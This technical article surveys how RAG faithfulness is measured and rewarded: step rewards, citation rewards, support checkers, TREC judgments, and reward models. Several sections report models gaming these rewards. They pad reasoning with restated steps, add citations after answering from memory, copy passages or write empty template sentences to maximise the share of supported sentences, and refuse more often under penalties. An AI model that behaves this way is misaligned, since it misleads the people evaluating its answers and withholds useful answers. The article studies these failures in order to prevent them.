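Human annotators labelled a test set of 437 traces (a trace is the full reasoning behind one answer) containing 2,044 steps. Two people labelled each step independently, and a fifth annotator settled disagreements. Agreement between the two independent labels, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the type of error.

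Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In one example, the model had to name the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The documents name his first club, IF Brommapojkarna, but not its location. The model added from memory that the club is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport.

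Some such traces involve no memory shortcut. In another case, a model misread a principle about fraud, but its next step took into account that the seller had not known about the defect, and it then chose the right option. The unfaithful first step did not lead to the answer.

The 49.5% comes from a test set of deliberately hard cases, so it is not an estimate for ordinary RAG answers. Pham and colleagues built the set from traces on which three LLM judges disagreed, and balanced it across the ten models. In the full pool of 160,000 traces, the judges were unanimous on 79.2% of steps. Choosing disputed traces probably left out many blatant errors, which may be more likely to make the final answer wrong. The same caution applies to the share of unfaithful steps, 44% on MuSiQue and 49% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

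The selection also makes the test hard for automatic judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 81.5 at telling faithful from unfaithful steps, GPT-5.4 had 78.5, and the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, had 77.5. Gemma's score fell to 68.8 when the prompt left out the list of error types, so listing the errors to look for seems to help a judge. Small models can also learn the task, as Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 49.6 to 71.2 after training on steps that the LLM judges had labelled.

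### Training with a score for each step

Pham and colleagues used GRPO to train models with and without a step-level reward. The basic reward was the answer's token F1, with a penalty for bad formatting. The step-level reward was the share of steps that a small Qwen3 model trained on the GRACE labels classified as faithful, and it was added to the basic reward with a weight of 1. An answer with an F1 of 1 and three faithful steps out of four would receive a total reward of 1.75.

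The table shows answer F1 on the multi-hop questions and the percentage of steps that two larger models, one Qwen and one Gemma, judged faithful across the tests.

| Model size | Training reward | Answer F1 | Faithful steps (Qwen) | Faithful steps (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| 1.7B | F1 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B | F1 and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 8B | None | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
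| 8B | F1 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B | F1 and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on F1 alone more than doubled its answer score but made its steps less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the 8-billion-parameter model. In a 4-billion-parameter model it rose slightly, from 77.3 to 77.7 as scored by the Qwen judge, so an answer-only reward does not always harm the reasoning. Adding the step reward improved both answers and steps at every size.

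These faithfulness scores have a weakness like the one in the VERITAS results. The Qwen judge was one of the three models that labelled the training data for the step reward, and the Gemma judge comes from the same family as another of the three. Higher scores therefore show that judges of this kind rate the trained models as more faithful, but human readers might not. A model can also raise a reward based on the share of faithful steps by adding padding. If a model with three faithful steps out of four adds four more that only restate a passage, its share rises from 75% to 87.5%.

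At full weight, a step reward can outweigh the answer reward. "British pound" with every step supported would earn 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while "pound sterling" with no supported step would earn 1. Full weight did not hurt accuracy in GRACE, but weights above 0.05 reduced accuracy in VERITAS. GRACE models received their documents with the question, but VERITAS models had to search for theirs, so a heavy reward for reasoning may have interfered with learning to search. The two studies also used different algorithms and judges.

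### What a citation reward checks

The citation-recall reward that Tan and colleagues describe only looks for markers such as "doc 2" in the response. Looking for citations seems like an easier way to tell where an answer came from, but this reward doesn't check whether the model used the document it cites. It can also miss a genuine citation, because a model that writes "the second document" has named its source but gets no reward.

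Tan and colleagues trained some models on this reward alone and others on answer match alone. They then tested the models on PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Citation recall | Answer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning first | 84.7 | 85.8 | 86.7 |
| 8B, answering directly | 74.1 | 74.9 | 76.6 |
| 30B, reasoning first | 84.5 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
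| 30B, answering directly | 73.8 | 75.5 | 76.7 |

In all four comparisons, the reward meant to encourage use of the documents helped less than the reward that ignored them. The differences are small, but they give no reason to think that rewarding markers teaches a model to rely on its documents.

A stricter reward depends on whether the cited text supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports, and a judge gives each cited claim 1 if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not, so an invented claim with a "doc 2" marker gets 0. A claim without a citation gets 1 only if it does not need one. A separate part of the reward checks that the cited sources exist.

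These scores still depend on how much text a citation covers. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the same documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four models to cite them. A judge measured precision (the share of cited chunks with relevant information) and recall (whether the cited chunks together supported the statement). Citation F1, which combines the two, was usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences, while answer correctness hardly changed. With single-sentence chunks, a model might cite the sentence that names a person but miss the next one, which gives his parentage.

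Chunk size can even reverse the ranking of two models. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 8B scored 0.536 with two-sentence chunks and Llama 70B scored 0.398, but Llama 70B scored higher with four-sentence chunks. Two models' citation scores are therefore comparable only if both cite chunks of the same size.

Rewarding only the answer can make citations worse. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter medical search agent, first on example rollouts and then with GRPO. With an answer-only reward, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with a citation that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The paper illustrates this kind of error with an agent that recommends the right heart drug but cites a trial for a 38% reduction in events when the trial found 14%.

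They then gave the agent credit for a correct answer only if a classifier found that the citations for each claim supported it. Accuracy was 75.1%, and unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, compared with 12.8% when the researchers rewarded support without making the answer credit depend on it. GPT-5.5 measured these rates, not the classifier that supplied the reward, so they are stronger evidence than scores from a training judge. Under this rule, a correct answer from memory with no supporting citation gets no credit for being correct, whereas under the VERITAS formula it loses only a few hundredths.

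### Citations added after the fact

An agent could still satisfy the conditional reward by answering from memory and then finding a document that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model that has memorized that Berlin is the capital of Germany may even cite a document that only praises the city's nightlife. A support checker can catch that error, but it would accept a document that names Berlin as the capital, even if the model did not get its answer from that document.

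Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then search for sources to cite. Command R+, the model in the planted-statement test, seems less prone to adding citations after the fact because it receives the documents before it answers. But Wallat and colleagues used a prompt from the model's developer with instructions to choose the documents to cite, write an answer without citations and then write a version with them. This order may lead the model to match citations to finished sentences, so other prompts could give different results.

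Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, a figure that comes from the planted-statement test. It does not measure the share of ordinary citations that the model added after the fact. In the same test, the figure was 55% for documents that the model had originally cited for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with a control the original lacked and applies it to search agents. It points out that the papers introducing Search-R1 and two similar agents report answer quality but not how many citations are faithful in this causal sense.

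*Cited but Unused* (2026) uses a more direct test. It replaces a value everywhere in the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the model again. If the harbour records now give 1892 for the lighthouse and the model answers 1892, it used the records. If it still answers 1887, the test counts the claim as coming from memory. The test discards cases where the model gives both values or neither, and it skips questions that already contain the value. One limitation is that the edit makes the documents conflict with the model's memory, so a model that took 1887 from the original records might fall back on memory if the new date seems implausible.

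### Supported steps and actual reasoning

Reasoning has the same problem as citations. Pham and colleagues separate context faithfulness, whether the documents support a step, from process faithfulness, whether the step reflects how the model actually reached its answer. GRACE measures only the former. The lighthouse question shows how the two can differ:

| What the model writes | What actually happened | Supported by the documents | Reflects the model's reasoning |
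|---|---|---|---|
| "The harbour records give 1887." | It took the date from the records. | Yes | Yes |
| "The harbour records give 1887." | It remembered the date and would have given it anyway. | Yes | No |
| "I remember that it was 1887." (only the keepers' page is in the context) | It remembered the date. | No | Yes |

A judge that reads the documents and the reasoning can distinguish the last row from the others, but not the first two from each other. The VERITAS links have the same limit, because they test whether one piece of text fits another, not whether one caused the other. A reward for supported reasoning could therefore teach a model to present recalled information as if it came from the documents.

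Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce that the retrieved text supports the answer, but not that it influenced the answer. They tested influence separately by replacing the retrieved text with irrelevant material. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the agent trained with the conditional reward and by 5 points for the one trained on answers alone.

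## Checking each claim against the documents

Whether or not the documents influenced an answer, a tester can check whether they support what it states. An answer of several sentences often mixes supported and unsupported statements, so most methods break it up first:

1. Split the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be true or false on their own.
2. For each claim, find the passages in the context that bear on it.
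3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Calculate the share of claims that have support.

support score = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the context for the lighthouse question contains the harbour records, which give 1887, and a page about the keepers. According to the page, Ada Moyle was the first keeper and lived at the station with her brother. A model answers: "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay began operating in 1887. Its first keeper was Ada Moyle, who lived there with her brother, and its tower is 31 metres high."

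| Claim | Evidence | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse at Orrin Bay began operating in 1887. | Harbour records | Yes |
| Its first keeper was Ada Moyle. | Keepers' page | Yes |
| Ada Moyle lived at the station with her brother. | Keepers' page | Yes |
| The tower is 31 metres high. | None | No |

The tower is 31 metres high, but neither document gives its height, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. It would be the same if the height were wrong.

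### How splitting changes the score

The same answer can get almost any score, depending on how the tester splits it:

| Way of splitting | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer as one claim | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Two sentences | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Four claims, as above | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Six claims, with the two about Ada Moyle each cut in half | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Four claims, with the height dropped as unimportant | 3 of 3 | 1 |

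Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the measurement and warn against comparing scores from different splitting rules. They discuss converting the claim verdicts back into sentence verdicts as one remedy. The four-claim and six-claim versions then both score 0.50, because each has one sentence with an unsupported part, but readers can no longer tell from the score which part of that sentence was wrong.

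Splitting can also change what a claim means. "She lived there with her brother" has to become "Ada Moyle lived at the Orrin Bay station with her brother". Otherwise a checker could accept the original claim because of a passage about another keeper.

Checking small units makes a single wrong detail easier to find. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a system, sold by their company, that checks the parts of a claim separately and combines the verdicts of three models. In one test set of news articles and multi-sentence summaries, 57 summaries contained something unsupported. One of the three models caught 21 of these when it judged each summary as a whole, and the full system caught 33. But on claims from Wikipedia, the system accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the single model accepted 88%. The system often rejected fair paraphrases and claims with one trivial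 detail missing from the source.

### Entailment models, small checkers and LLM judges

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. For RAG, the first text is a passage and the second is a claim. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes AlignScore as extending this idea by training one model on entailment, question answering and other tasks.

Small support checkers learn from documents paired with supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck uses artificially generated pairs, and Hobbs and Hinson credit it with showing that a small model trained this way could match GPT-4. FactCG uses more complex artificial claims, which combine facts from different parts of a document. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text.

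An LLM judge needs only an instruction, but the instruction may not make clear what counts as unsupported. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, a method developed at the company Vectara that gives the judge examples of hallucinations labelled by people. It covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. Tamber and colleagues report that the examples substantially improve the judge's evaluations.

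The usual test for support checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 test claims from 11 human-labelled datasets. Its metric is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2

The largest of the 11 datasets, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. A checker that accepted every claim would be right 92% of the time there, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets. The MiniCheck figure comes from *HalluGuard* (2025) and the others from Hobbs and Hinson.

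| Checker | Type | Claims tested | Balanced accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | Small support checker | All 29,320 | 77.4% | October 2025 |
| nimble-v4, 9B | Decision model | All 29,320 | 77.8% | November 2026 |
| nimble-v4-max, 27B | Decision model | All 29,320 | 79.5% | November 2026 |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | All 29,320 | 79.5% | November 2026 |
| A frontier model with one instruction | LLM judge | Sample of 2,992 | 79.6% | November 2026 |

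MiniCheck is only about two points behind the best systems. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so this test can't distinguish the top systems. The highest achievable score on the test may also be below 100%. On ExpertQA, which has questions from specialists, the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%, and noise in the human labels could be part of the reason. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

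The checkers differ more in the kinds of errors they make than in balanced accuracy. On the sample, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and rejected 79.5% of unsupported ones. One of the decision models in GauntletScore, used alone, accepted 89.5% and rejected 67.8%. Its balanced accuracy was only a point lower, but it accepted about a third of the unsupported claims.

Which error matters more depends on how common unsupported claims are. Hobbs and Hinson cite Vectara's leaderboard for October 2026, where the latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. When most claims are supported, even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms. GauntletScore's error rates on RAGTruth imply that it flagged about 3,430 claims, of which only a third were unsupported. The decision model flagged about 2,100 and was right about nearly half, but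 it missed more than twice as many unsupported claims as GauntletScore did.

Agreement between checkers can reduce this work. Two decision models both confidently accepted 5,911 of the test claims, only a fifth of the total, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. A tester could accept such claims automatically and use the slower judge only for the rest.

### Long documents and claims that need several passages

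Checkers tend to do worse on long documents. The same decision model had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. GauntletScore fell less, from 81.0% to 77.4%. The datasets contribute different numbers of short and long documents, so length may not explain the whole drop.

A checker can read less text by searching the context for the passages most relevant to each claim. But the search may miss the evidence, which makes a supported claim look unsupported. Searching also works badly for a claim that something is missing from the documents. If a model writes "The documents do not give the height of the tower", no single passage can confirm it, so the checker has to read everything.

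Another way is to check the claim against each passage separately and keep the highest score. This fails when the evidence is spread across several passages. For example, the claim that the currency used where Billy Giles died is the pound sterling involves three hops, each of which needs a separate passage. None of these passages supports the whole claim, so a checker that reads them one at a time should reject it, even though it follows from the three together.

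The tester can give the checker all three passages at once or split the claim into its three hops. Splitting requires a further check that the hops fit together, because a model could state three supported facts about three different places and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. FactCG is trained on claims that combine facts, which is meant to help with such cases.

A checker may judge less accurately when the prompt contains more passages. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tried giving GPT-4o several cited passages at once, and their impression was that it judged better with one at a time. They did not report measurements, and newer models may handle several passages better. A sensible compromise is to check each claim against single passages first, then check any rejected claim against the combined evidence.

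### True details that the evidence leaves out

A checker also needs the right definition of an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, published in October, compare two labels that researchers both call "hallucination":

- Under a faithfulness label, an answer is wrong if the reference fails to support any claim in it.
- Under a factual label, an answer is wrong if any claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is false.

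Suppose the reference answer is "1995" and a model writes that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 with the Chicago Bulls. The team is correct but the reference doesn't mention it, so the answer is an error under the faithfulness label and acceptable under the factual one. If the model had named the wrong team, the answer would be an error under both.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Three small models answered each question. One person gave all 900 answers a factual label, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.81. The researchers then gave LLM judges the short reference answers, once with a faithfulness prompt and once with a factual prompt. They also tested T5-11B, an entailment model, which cannot apply the factual criterion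 because it only compares the two texts.

The table shows each checker's agreement with the human factual labels, measured by kappa. The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers.

| Checker | Faithfulness criterion | Factual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
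| T5-11B | 0.03 to 0.05 | – |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 300 Mistral-7B answers even though the annotator had accepted them. With the factual prompt, it flagged 40 such answers. Extra details caused much of the disagreement. When the researchers removed these details from a set of answers, the share of factually correct answers flagged under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

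The human labels measured something other than faithfulness, so the low figures do not show that GPT-5.4 or T5-11B is bad at judging it. Both models may have applied the faithfulness criterion quite accurately to references only a few words long. Faithfulness is usually the goal in RAG, so a judge should compare the answer with the retrieved documents instead of the reference answer. If a retrieved passage says that Jordan rejoined the Bulls, it supports that detail even though the reference leaves it out.

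The results for Claude Opus 4.7 suggest the opposite risk. Its verdicts stayed close to the factual labels even with the faithfulness prompt, so it may have relied on its stored knowledge to accept many true details. A judge that behaves this way in a RAG test would accept the claim about the 31-metre tower, which the test should catch. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two leading models behaved so differently.

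Judges of short answers have a similar weakness. When the reference answer was swapped for a different one, many judges rejected answers that matched the new reference because it conflicted with their memory. It may help to state in the prompt that true but undocumented details count as unsupported, and to require the judge to quote the sentence that supports each claim. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the context.

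### Human and automatic judgments at TREC

The largest comparisons between people and LLM judges come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs. Its RAG track asks research groups to answer complex questions from web documents and to cite a source for each sentence. NIST's assessors then judge whether the first cited passage supports each sentence fully, partly or not at all.

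In 2024, human assessors graded how well the passage supported the sentence in 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, without seeing an automatic grade. GPT-4o gave the same grade in 56% of cases. Chance agreement would have been about 34%, given how often each used the three grades, so kappa was only about 0.33. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%. On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

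Some of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors came from the assessors' mistakes. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues had another person regrade 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On the pairs first graded without suggestions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes graded a sentence as fully supported when the passage did not support it at all, which the researchers suspect happened because they relied on their own knowledge. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating security specialists as police, ignoring the end of a sentence, or grading a sentence as partially supported by a passage that was merely on the same topic.

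Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Full support counts 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. The track reports two averages:

weighted precision = total support / sentences with a citation

weighted recall = total support / all sentences

If an answer has one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50.

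GPT-OSS 120B ranked the competing systems much as the assessors did, but its scores were consistently higher. The assessors gave the best-supported system a precision of 0.84, while the model gave it 0.95. For another system, the scores were 0.41 and 0.68. Because the gap varies, it can reverse the order of two systems. The assessors scored a third system slightly higher than the second, at 0.45, but the model scored it lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.68. These averages cover 17 long questions, so small differences between systems may not mean much.

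Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the model can reliably replace people in ranking whole systems. That seems fair when the differences are clear, but the model's scores are not good estimates of how much support an answer has. The human scores can also be too low, because a sentence that draws on two documents may get only partial credit when the assessor reads just the first.

A high support score is also a weak sign that an answer is useful. Of the 20 systems whose coverage people checked by hand, the one with the best support covered only 16% of the subtopics in the questions, the lowest share. The system with the highest coverage, 70%, had a support precision of 0.36. The problem is worse when the support score becomes a training reward, because a model can raise it by stating less.

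### Why general reward models do badly

A reward model avoids splitting by giving the whole answer one score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where people or another model have chosen the better one. A common method fits the scores to this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The formula has no term for the documents. The reward model learns what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. In general chat data, those differences are mainly in helpfulness, fluency and style. An answer that invents the engineer Thomas Pell may look more helpful than one that gives only the date.

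*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models and LLM judges on 1,485 pairs of RAG answers. The questions come from 18 datasets, the documents from six search methods, and the answers from 24 models. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, the pairs test four abilities that matter in RAG: following a chain of reasoning, citing precisely, declining to answer when the documents are insufficient, and resisting false documents. Four commercial models scored the answers, and the researchers discarded those with inconsistent scores. The remaining preferences correlated with human ones at 0.84.

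The best model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, chose the preferred answer in 78.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 85.9% on general helpfulness but only 68.1% on citations. GPT-4o scored 69.2% overall. Since models also produced the preference labels, some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, especially on multi-hop reasoning, where the labels' correlation with human judgments was lowest, at 0.74.

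ContextualJudgeBench, from 2025, has 2,000 pairs of answers that test refusals, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness in question answering and summaries. A model that compares two answers directly has to choose the right one in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3% under this rule. Order doesn't affect a reward model that scores each answer separately, so its baseline for random guessing is 50%.

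Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, used the benchmark to compare general reward models with ones they had trained for RAG:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Correct refusals | Faithful answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 8.0% | 72.8% | 59.4% |
| Skywork, Gemma 27B | 80,000 | 23.2% | 76.8% | 59.7% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 2.4 million | 31.2% | 75.2% | 57.0% |
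| RAGferee, Mistral 24B | 4,000 | 81.6% | 87.2% | 75.2% |

The refusal column covers questions the documents can't answer, and the next covers faithfulness in question answering. The general models did much worse than guessing on refusals. They had learned to prefer an answer over an admission that the evidence was missing, and 2.4 million training pairs did not correct this.

To build the RAGferee pairs, Coman and colleagues had several models answer real search queries from retrieved documents. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled whether each answer addressed the question and whether the documents supported it. A preferred answer had to pass both tests, and a rejected one failed at least one. Some questions came with related passages but not the crucial ones, and for these the preferred response was to decline to answer. Training needed the retrieved text. When the researchers left it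 out but chose pairs the same way, the 24-billion-parameter model's overall score fell to 56.9%.

### Length as a false clue

Reward models trained on preference pairs made for RAG can still learn the wrong thing. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They made six contexts for each question, three with the supporting passage among nine irrelevant ones and three with only irrelevant passages. Four models answered each question in each context, and an LLM judge labelled the 2,400 responses, which produced 1,220 preference pairs.

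In these pairs, a proper refusal was often much shorter than the invented answer, while a complete answer was often longer than an incomplete one. Franzone and colleagues used ordinary language models as reward models, scoring each response by its probability. The usual score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so every extra token lowers it. If each token contributes −0.5, a refusal of 12 tokens scores −6 and an answer of 80 tokens scores −40, whatever the documents contain. Dividing by the number of tokens gives both responses −0.5. The researchers used this average when testing on the legal pairs, but quality was still linked to length in the training pairs.

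They then rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred answers in length and structure while keeping the original faults. These are the results for Ministral-8B on the legal test pairs:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

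Training on ContextualJudgeBench alone gave a score of 67.6%. Adding the original legal pairs changed it to 66.0%, a difference well within the noise for a test set of only 156 pairs. Adding the length-balanced pairs instead raised it to 84.9%, a gain of about 17 points, which is larger than the noise. Some of that gain may not come from better judgment of the evidence, because the rewriting may have introduced patterns of its own that the model could learn.

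Tests on US law give some independent evidence. Accuracy on questions about housing statutes rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. The model had chosen "yes" almost every time before training, but afterwards it got 74.2% of the questions whose correct answer was "no" right. It gained only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little on either test. No legal expert checked the labels, although three other LLM judges mostly agreed with them.

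### Validating a checker on your own documents

A good score on a public test may not carry over to a company's contracts or a hospital's records. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck-7B was 71.7% accurate on one set of financial documents, and 86.7% accurate after further training on financial examples. The same training added only 6.4 and 4.0 points on two other financial sets, so even a checker adapted to the right field needs to be tested on the documents it will be used on.

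The sample should come from answers the tester's own system wrote. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on invented errors, which are easier to collect, does not necessarily carry over to a model's natural mistakes. The sample should include long documents, claims that need several passages to check, and questions the documents can't answer.

Before anyone labels the sample, the tester has to set rules for splitting answers into claims and for labeling partial support, and state that details missing from the documents count as unsupported, even if they are true. Two people should then label each claim independently, without seeing the checker's label, and mark the sentence they relied on. Marking the sentence makes it harder to accept a claim from memory. A third person can settle disagreements, and should also review claims that both people labeled unsupported but the checker labeled supported,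 since the TREC assessors sometimes missed evidence in the documents.

Unsupported claims are usually a small share of the sample. If they make up a tenth, finding 100 of them takes about 1,000 labels. Even then, if a checker catches 80 of the 100, its estimated detection rate has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Adding claims that the checker has flagged takes fewer labels, but it leaves out the unsupported claims that the checker misses, so part of the sample must remain random.

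Many checkers return a probability, so the tester has to choose the cut-off above which a claim counts as supported. The tester should choose it using one half of the labelled questions and measure the reported error rates on the other half. All claims about one document are best kept in the same half, because they tend to share the same difficulties. The tester can also use the two error rates to correct the overall support score, with the same formula as for judges of short answers.

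Finally, the tester can find out whether the checker relies on its own memory. The tester takes claims that the checker correctly accepted and changes the relevant fact everywhere in the documents, but leaves the claims as they were. If the harbour records now give 1892, the checker should reject "1887". It should also reject the claim when the records are missing. Well-known facts work best for this test because a checker is most likely to have memorized them.

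## Rewarding supported sentences without rewarding copying

A support checker can judge every sentence correctly and still provide a poor training reward. The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one from the documents, so a model can raise its score without writing more accurate sentences of its own. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much models do this and proposed a reward that gives no credit for copied sentences. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, took the opposite view and trained models to copy more.

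### How copying raises the reward

The reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a support checker accepts. Pham, Vu and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also appear in the retrieved passages. Any other sentence counts as self-written (they say "authored").

The reward is then an average of two support rates, one for each kind of sentence, weighted by how common each kind is:

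reward = copied share × copied support rate + (1 − copied share) × self-written support rate

Rearranging the terms gives:

reward = self-written support rate + copied share × (copied support rate − self-written support rate)

Suppose the passages support 98% of the sentences a model copies and 80% of those it writes itself, and the reward is the share of all its sentences that are supported. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.872. If it copies 70%, the reward rises to 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.926, even though the passages still support only 80% of the sentences it writes itself.

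To measure the gap between the two rates, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from each of four models. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's self-written sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. On RAGTruth, human labelers found errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker alone does not explain the difference.

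The checker also accepted self-written sentences more often when they resembled a passage. It accepted 74.8% of the least similar third and 91.4% of the most similar third. Some of this gap may come from bias towards familiar wording, and some may come from real errors, which are easier to make in a loose paraphrase.

Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of the eight answers increased copying for every model and dataset. A more accurate checker would not prevent this. Even if J, which compares a checker's false positives and false negatives, were a perfect 1, copying would still score higher on average as long as the model made more mistakes when using its own words.

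### Training on the share of supported sentences

Pham, Vu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested the results on ASQA. In the table, "copied" is the share of words in copied runs, whereas the formula above uses the share of copied sentences. "Empty" is the share of supported self-written sentences that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. The study's "exact match" is the share of reference answers that appear somewhere in the response, so it is closer to substring match.

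| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

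Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the reference answers. By the end, 81% of the model's answers had no self-written sentence. Because the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, each extra sentence can lower it, and the safest answer is a single copied sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. It copied almost nothing and instead produced template sentences, most often "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its reward was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5.

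DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, here with the better-supported one as the preferred answer. It also increased copying. Even when the two answers in every pair copied almost equally, the copied share rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

The problem is older than RAG rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write summaries that people preferred. The models became "smart copiers" that copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries whole from the source. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on example summaries. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy, but had never told them to penalize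 copying.

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compared summarization systems with a control that copied to the same degree, and found that several methods for improving faithfulness did not consistently beat it. The same comparison would be useful for RAG models, because a higher support score may only reflect more copying.

### Penalties that shift the shortcut

A common defence against reward hacking is to penalize a model for drifting from its original version. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much the two versions' word probabilities differ. It held copying at 39.2%, close to the original level, but refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and less informative.

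A stronger penalty would probably not fix this. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. At the study's strength of 0.04, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e^2.5, or about 12. Doubling the strength reduces this factor to about 3.5. Training still shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers, whether the higher score comes from copying or from better writing. Pham, Vu and colleagues argue this from the formula and did not test stronger penalties.

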